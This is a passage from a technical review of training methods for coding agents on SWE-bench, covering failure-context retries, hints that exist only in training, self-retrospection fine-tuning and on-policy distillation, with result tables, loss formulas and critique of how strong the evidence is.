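| GRPO | 38.9 | 48.5 | 15.7 |
| FC-SWE, retries without failure context | 40.4 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
| FC-SWE | 41.7 | 52.8 | 19.0 |

The comparison matches the number of attempts at test time but not the training compute. FC-SWE ran up to 256 attempts per update, while GRPO trained on 128. FC-SWE had about half of its first-attempt lead even when its retries had no failure context, so that half may come from the extra attempts. Each method had only one training run, and GRPO's first-attempt total varied from 179 to 206 tasks between test rounds. The clearest result, in the last column, is that training with failure context raised the repair rate from 12.6 to 19.0 percent.

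Feedback on a failed attempt doesn't help a policy that hasn't been trained to use it. The GRPO policy repaired 18.6 percent of its first failures when it started again without feedback, but only 15.7 percent with feedback. The FC-SWE policy did better with feedback, repairing 19.0 percent compared with 17.0 percent when it started again. Even for that policy, seeing only the failed patch lowered the rate to 15.7 percent, while seeing only the test output gave the highest rate, 20.4 percent. The old patch may keep the agent from trying a different approach.

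In one case, an issue in the astronomy library Astropy discussed first warning users about an automatic conversion and later removing it. The FC-SWE policy removed the conversion and added a warning, and both target tests failed. After reading the output, it deleted the warning and passed. The GRPO policy resubmitted essentially the same patch. Liufu and colleagues caution that passing these tests doesn't establish that the new patch does what the issue proposed. The agent may have learned only what the tests required, and a developer with a new bug usually doesn't have such tests to give it.

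### Hints that exist only during training

A weak policy may not be able to work out the fix even with the test output. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 817 tasks with hints from a stronger model. After a failure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the issue, the developers' patch and the error trace, and wrote a hint containing a plan, an explanation of what to correct, and the files and functions to change. The agent then started over with the hint in its prompt.

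Hints that named the place to edit raised the share of successful attempts only from 16.9 to 20.3 percent, so most of the difficulty evidently remained.

The method updates the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of attempts at the same task:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the task, y⁺ is an attempt that passed, y⁻ is one that failed, π₀ is the reference model, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the policy makes the passing attempt more probable relative to the failing one.

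The main safeguard against dependence on hints is that the trainer stores each passing attempt under the plain issue text, even if the run had a hint, so the policy learns to produce it without help. The hinted prompt also tells the agent to explain its reasoning as if it had not seen the hint. The researchers kept hinted attempts out of the fine-tuning that came before DPO. When they trained a comparison model by fine-tuning alone, adding hinted attempts lowered its score from 20.8 to 16.8 percent, and they suspect that it overfitted to the hint prompt. Despite these safeguards, an attempt can still go straight to the right file when nothing in the issue points there.

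The trained model solved 22.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified with no hints at test time, up from 9.4 percent before training. Training the same way without hinted attempts reached 19.8 percent. The difference of 2.6 points, or 13 tasks, is smaller than the 3.6-point standard deviation the researchers report for the higher score. With 32 tries per task, the gap was 4.2 points. The agent followed a fixed sequence of finding the code and then repairing it, so the experiment provides little evidence about attempts with dozens of turns.

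### Fine-tuning on the agent's own explanations

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, remove the reward from the update altogether. In their method, ROFT (retrospection-only fine-tuning), the agent attempts a task and then writes four short explanations of what happened. The prompt asks for an important decision, the evidence for or against it, a correction if it was wrong, and signs that would show when the lesson applies. The trainer fine-tunes the model to reproduce those explanations:

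L = −(1/T) · Σ log π(yⱼ | h, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where yⱼ is a token of the explanation, h is a shortened record of the attempt with its patch and test results, and T is the number of explanation tokens. The trainer masks the attempt itself, so no action directly becomes more or less probable. Later attempts don't see the explanations, so any benefit has to come through the changed weights.

In one attempt, an agent tried to fix a Python library that failed when a database model had a column called `session`, because an internal function used the same name for a parameter. The agent renamed the parameter in that function but missed a second function with the same fault, and a test failed. In its explanation, the agent identified the omission and recommended checking related functions whenever an internal name might clash with a user's.

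The comparison with GRPO used Qwen3.5-4B and 767 tasks that the base model had passed at least once and failed at least once in three tries. Choosing these tasks favours GRPO, which needs groups of attempts that include both passes and failures.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | ROFT, 20 updates (%) | GRPO, 40 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.2 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.9 | 29.0 | 25.3 |

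ROFT leads GRPO by only six tasks on Verified and by 27 of 731 on Pro, though the 26.8 percent Pro score in the paper's abstract would shrink that second lead to 11. ROFT's time saving is clearer. It reached 49.0 percent on Verified after ten updates and 1.29 hours, while GRPO took 8.30 hours for its 40 updates on the same number of processors. With Qwen3.5-9B, ROFT scored 58.8 percent and GRPO 55.8 percent after 20 updates each.

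Light and colleagues also looked at which actions training made more probable. They had GPT-6 Astra label the turns in 254 attempts as correct, incorrect, mixed or uncertain. After ten updates, ROFT had raised the probability of 32 percent of correct turns and 21 percent of incorrect ones. For GRPO the figures were 44 and 45 percent, as expected when every turn shares one score.

### Why the gains level off

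It isn't obvious why ROFT should teach the model anything. ROFT trains the policy to reproduce text that it has just written in the same context. The average of ∇ log π over text sampled from the policy is zero, which is why a trainer can subtract a baseline. So if the sampling followed the policy's probabilities exactly, the average update would also be zero, whatever the explanation contained.

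The sampling isn't quite exact. The trainer draws explanations at a temperature of 0.9, which favours likelier words, so a word with a probability of 60 percent comes up about 61 percent of the time. Training on such text makes the model more confident in what it already tended to write. The explanations may also come from slightly older weights. This account is an inference, and the experiments don't vary the temperature, but some results fit it. Removing the final test verdict from the prompt left the score on Verified unchanged at 49.2 percent. Fine-tuning the model on its own unfiltered attempts, both successes and failures, reached 47.0 percent, a gain more than half as large as ROFT's.

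Other results suggest that the content of the explanations matters. When the prompt asked how the agent could have solved the task faster, its attempts became 11.7 percent shorter. Giving double weight to the parts of explanations that cited evidence or corrections raised the success rate on training tasks by nearly 4 points, though with a standard error of about 2 points.

ROFT's training reward peaked at 0.563 near update 18 and fell to 0.483 by update 40. Light and colleagues suspect that the explanations become repetitive as training returns to familiar tasks, since both the loss and the entropy of the explanations fall. Both would also fall on new tasks if the model grew more confident in the same phrases. The method doesn't check whether an explanation is right, so it reinforces a plausible mistake as much as a correct explanation.

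Adding GRPO could supply the missing check. Light and colleagues added an explanation step to each GRPO attempt and describe the combination as effective after 20 updates, but they don't discuss the size of the gain. The two signals cover different cases. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has no signal to learn from, but the failures still yield explanations. The tests, meanwhile, keep adding facts that the model can't invent. It is an open question whether the combination keeps improving after ROFT alone levels off.

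ROFT was also tested on single tasks that the base model had failed in all 64 tries. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75 percent on a SymPy task and 3.29 percent on a SymbiFlow task. This is weak evidence that the model learned to solve them, because a model with a constant 1.75 percent success rate would fail all 64 tries about a third of the time.

### A teacher that scores every token

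After runs SW1 to SW6 ended with a stable model that solved no new bugs, Verma turned to *on-policy distillation*. The model in training, the *student*, generates its own attempts, and a stronger model, the *teacher*, is used to compute how probable each token was given the same text. The loss at each token is the *reverse KL* divergence between the student and the teacher, with no reward term. Trainers use the same quantity as a penalty against collapse, but they measure it against the starting model.

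A cheaper version uses only the token that the student actually wrote and treats the teacher's opinion as an advantage:

A = log q − log p

where p is the student's probability for that token and q is the teacher's.

Suppose the student assigns a 60 percent probability to submitting its patch now, while the teacher assigns 5 percent because the leap-year rule is still missing. The advantage for submitting is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. Earlier in the same attempt, the student opened the right file, a choice to which it assigned 20 percent and the teacher 80 percent, so that choice gets about +1.4. GRPO would have given both choices the same negative value. The teacher can provide these numbers even when every attempt fails.

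Verma's recipe adds several conditions:

- The student must already write valid tool calls, or it needs ordinary fine-tuning first.
- The loss covers only the student's tokens, as in reinforcement learning.
- Both models must split text into the same tokens and see the conversation in the same format.
- The training tasks should be ones that the teacher usually solves and the student usually doesn't. If both solve a task, there is little to learn, and if both fail, the student copies the teacher's mistakes.

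The teacher also takes up hardware, occupying four of eight processors in Verma's layout. Compressing it saves memory but changes the probabilities that the student learns from, so the recipe calls for first comparing the compressed and original teachers on a sample, then doing a short trial run. All this is a recommendation for coding agents, but the one completed test was on school mathematics, where the student was already close to the teacher and gained about one point.

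*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on repository repair. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, made one attempt at each of about 5,000 tasks, with Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher. The student trained on its failed and unfinished attempts as well as its successes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four test runs.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
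|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's attempts | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (Uni-Agent) | 59.2 | – | – |
| Distillation, reverse KL | 60.5 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
| Distillation, sampled token only | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 |

Distillation gained 2.0 to 3.8 points on every benchmark. Copying the teacher's attempts made the student worse, but this comparison is harsh because the researchers didn't remove the teacher's failures. The 1.3- and 2.5-point leads over reinforcement learning are only suggestive, because the reinforcement learning figure comes from Uni-Agent, an open-source project, and not from the runs in which the researchers held the tasks and settings fixed.

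The student can learn from attempts collected before training. In a second experiment, on about 4,000 internal tasks, the team collected all attempts from the untrained student and had the teacher score them once. This cut compute from 1,024 to 416 GPU-hours, and the trained student still beat the untrained one on all three benchmarks.

They also relaxed Verma's rule about shared tokens by matching the pieces of text that both models split the same way and averaging over the rest. With a DeepSeek teacher that splits text differently, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air improved from 59.9 to 62.5 percent on Verified and from 35.8 to 39.7 percent on Pro.

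### How distillation can collapse

Training can become unstable even with a signal on every token. When He and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the reverse KL loss, the model began to repeat itself badly while the loss kept falling. They say a likely cause is that the loss, to save compute, covers only the student's 128 most likely tokens at each position and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

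With this shortcut, the student can lower its loss by moving probability out of the scored set. Suppose the student and teacher agree exactly and the 128 scored tokens hold nearly all the probability, so the loss is zero. If the student moves a tenth of its probability onto unscored tokens, each ratio p/q of student to teacher probability falls to 0.9. The loss, a weighted average of log(p/q), then falls to log 0.9, or −0.105, although the student is now writing more tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

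The Qwen student trained well with the same loss. The researchers suggest that GLM disagreed with its teacher more often, which made the flaw's effects worse. Training on sampled tokens alone caused no repetition and needs only one number per position from the teacher.

### The need for a better model

Distillation requires a teacher model that already does the task better than the student. The trainer also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which usually means running the teacher from its weights. A company with the strongest model has no outside teacher, but it can train specialist models by reinforcement learning and distil them into one model of the same size, as He and colleagues note that companies do. In that case, reinforcement learning must still produce the skills before distillation can combine them.

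A student may also take on the teacher's faults. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes training agents on more than 200,000 recorded attempts by two stronger models, and its developers warn that the students are tied to those models' performance and probably inherit their biases and errors. These students learn by copying finished attempts, but a teacher that scores the student's text would pass on its preferences in the same way.

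### What remains when the extra information is gone

| Method | What training adds to pass or fail | Who supplies it | Needed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-SWE | Failed patch and test output | The task's own tests | For informed retries |
| Agent-RLVR | A plan and the place to edit | A stronger model that sees the developers' patch | No |
| ROFT | Explanations of attempts | The policy itself | No |
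| On-policy distillation | A score for every token | A stronger model that sees what the student sees | No |

FC-SWE loses the most when its extra information is missing. If both policies start again after a failure, the repair rates above imply that FC-SWE solves about 51.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified within two attempts and GRPO about 50.2 percent, so the 4.3-point lead shrinks to 1.4 points. An agent could write its own tests to replace the hidden ones, but Liufu and colleagues leave that for future work, and advice based on weak tests would be less useful.

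The other methods don't rely on anything that is missing at deployment, but what the student learns depends on what its helper could see. A distillation teacher reads the same history as the student, so its advice rests on evidence the student will also have later. The hint writer in *Agent-RLVR* knew the answer, so some of its advice may be impossible to work out from the issue alone. ROFT uses no outside help, so it is the easiest to apply where no stronger model exists, but the model can learn only what it can infer from its own attempts and their results.

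These methods can't be ranked by their reported scores. FC-SWE and ROFT both start from Qwen3.5-4B, yet the untrained model solves 27.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified in one study and 44.2 percent in the other. The studies used different agent software and context limits, and that 16-point difference is larger than the gain from any training method in either study.
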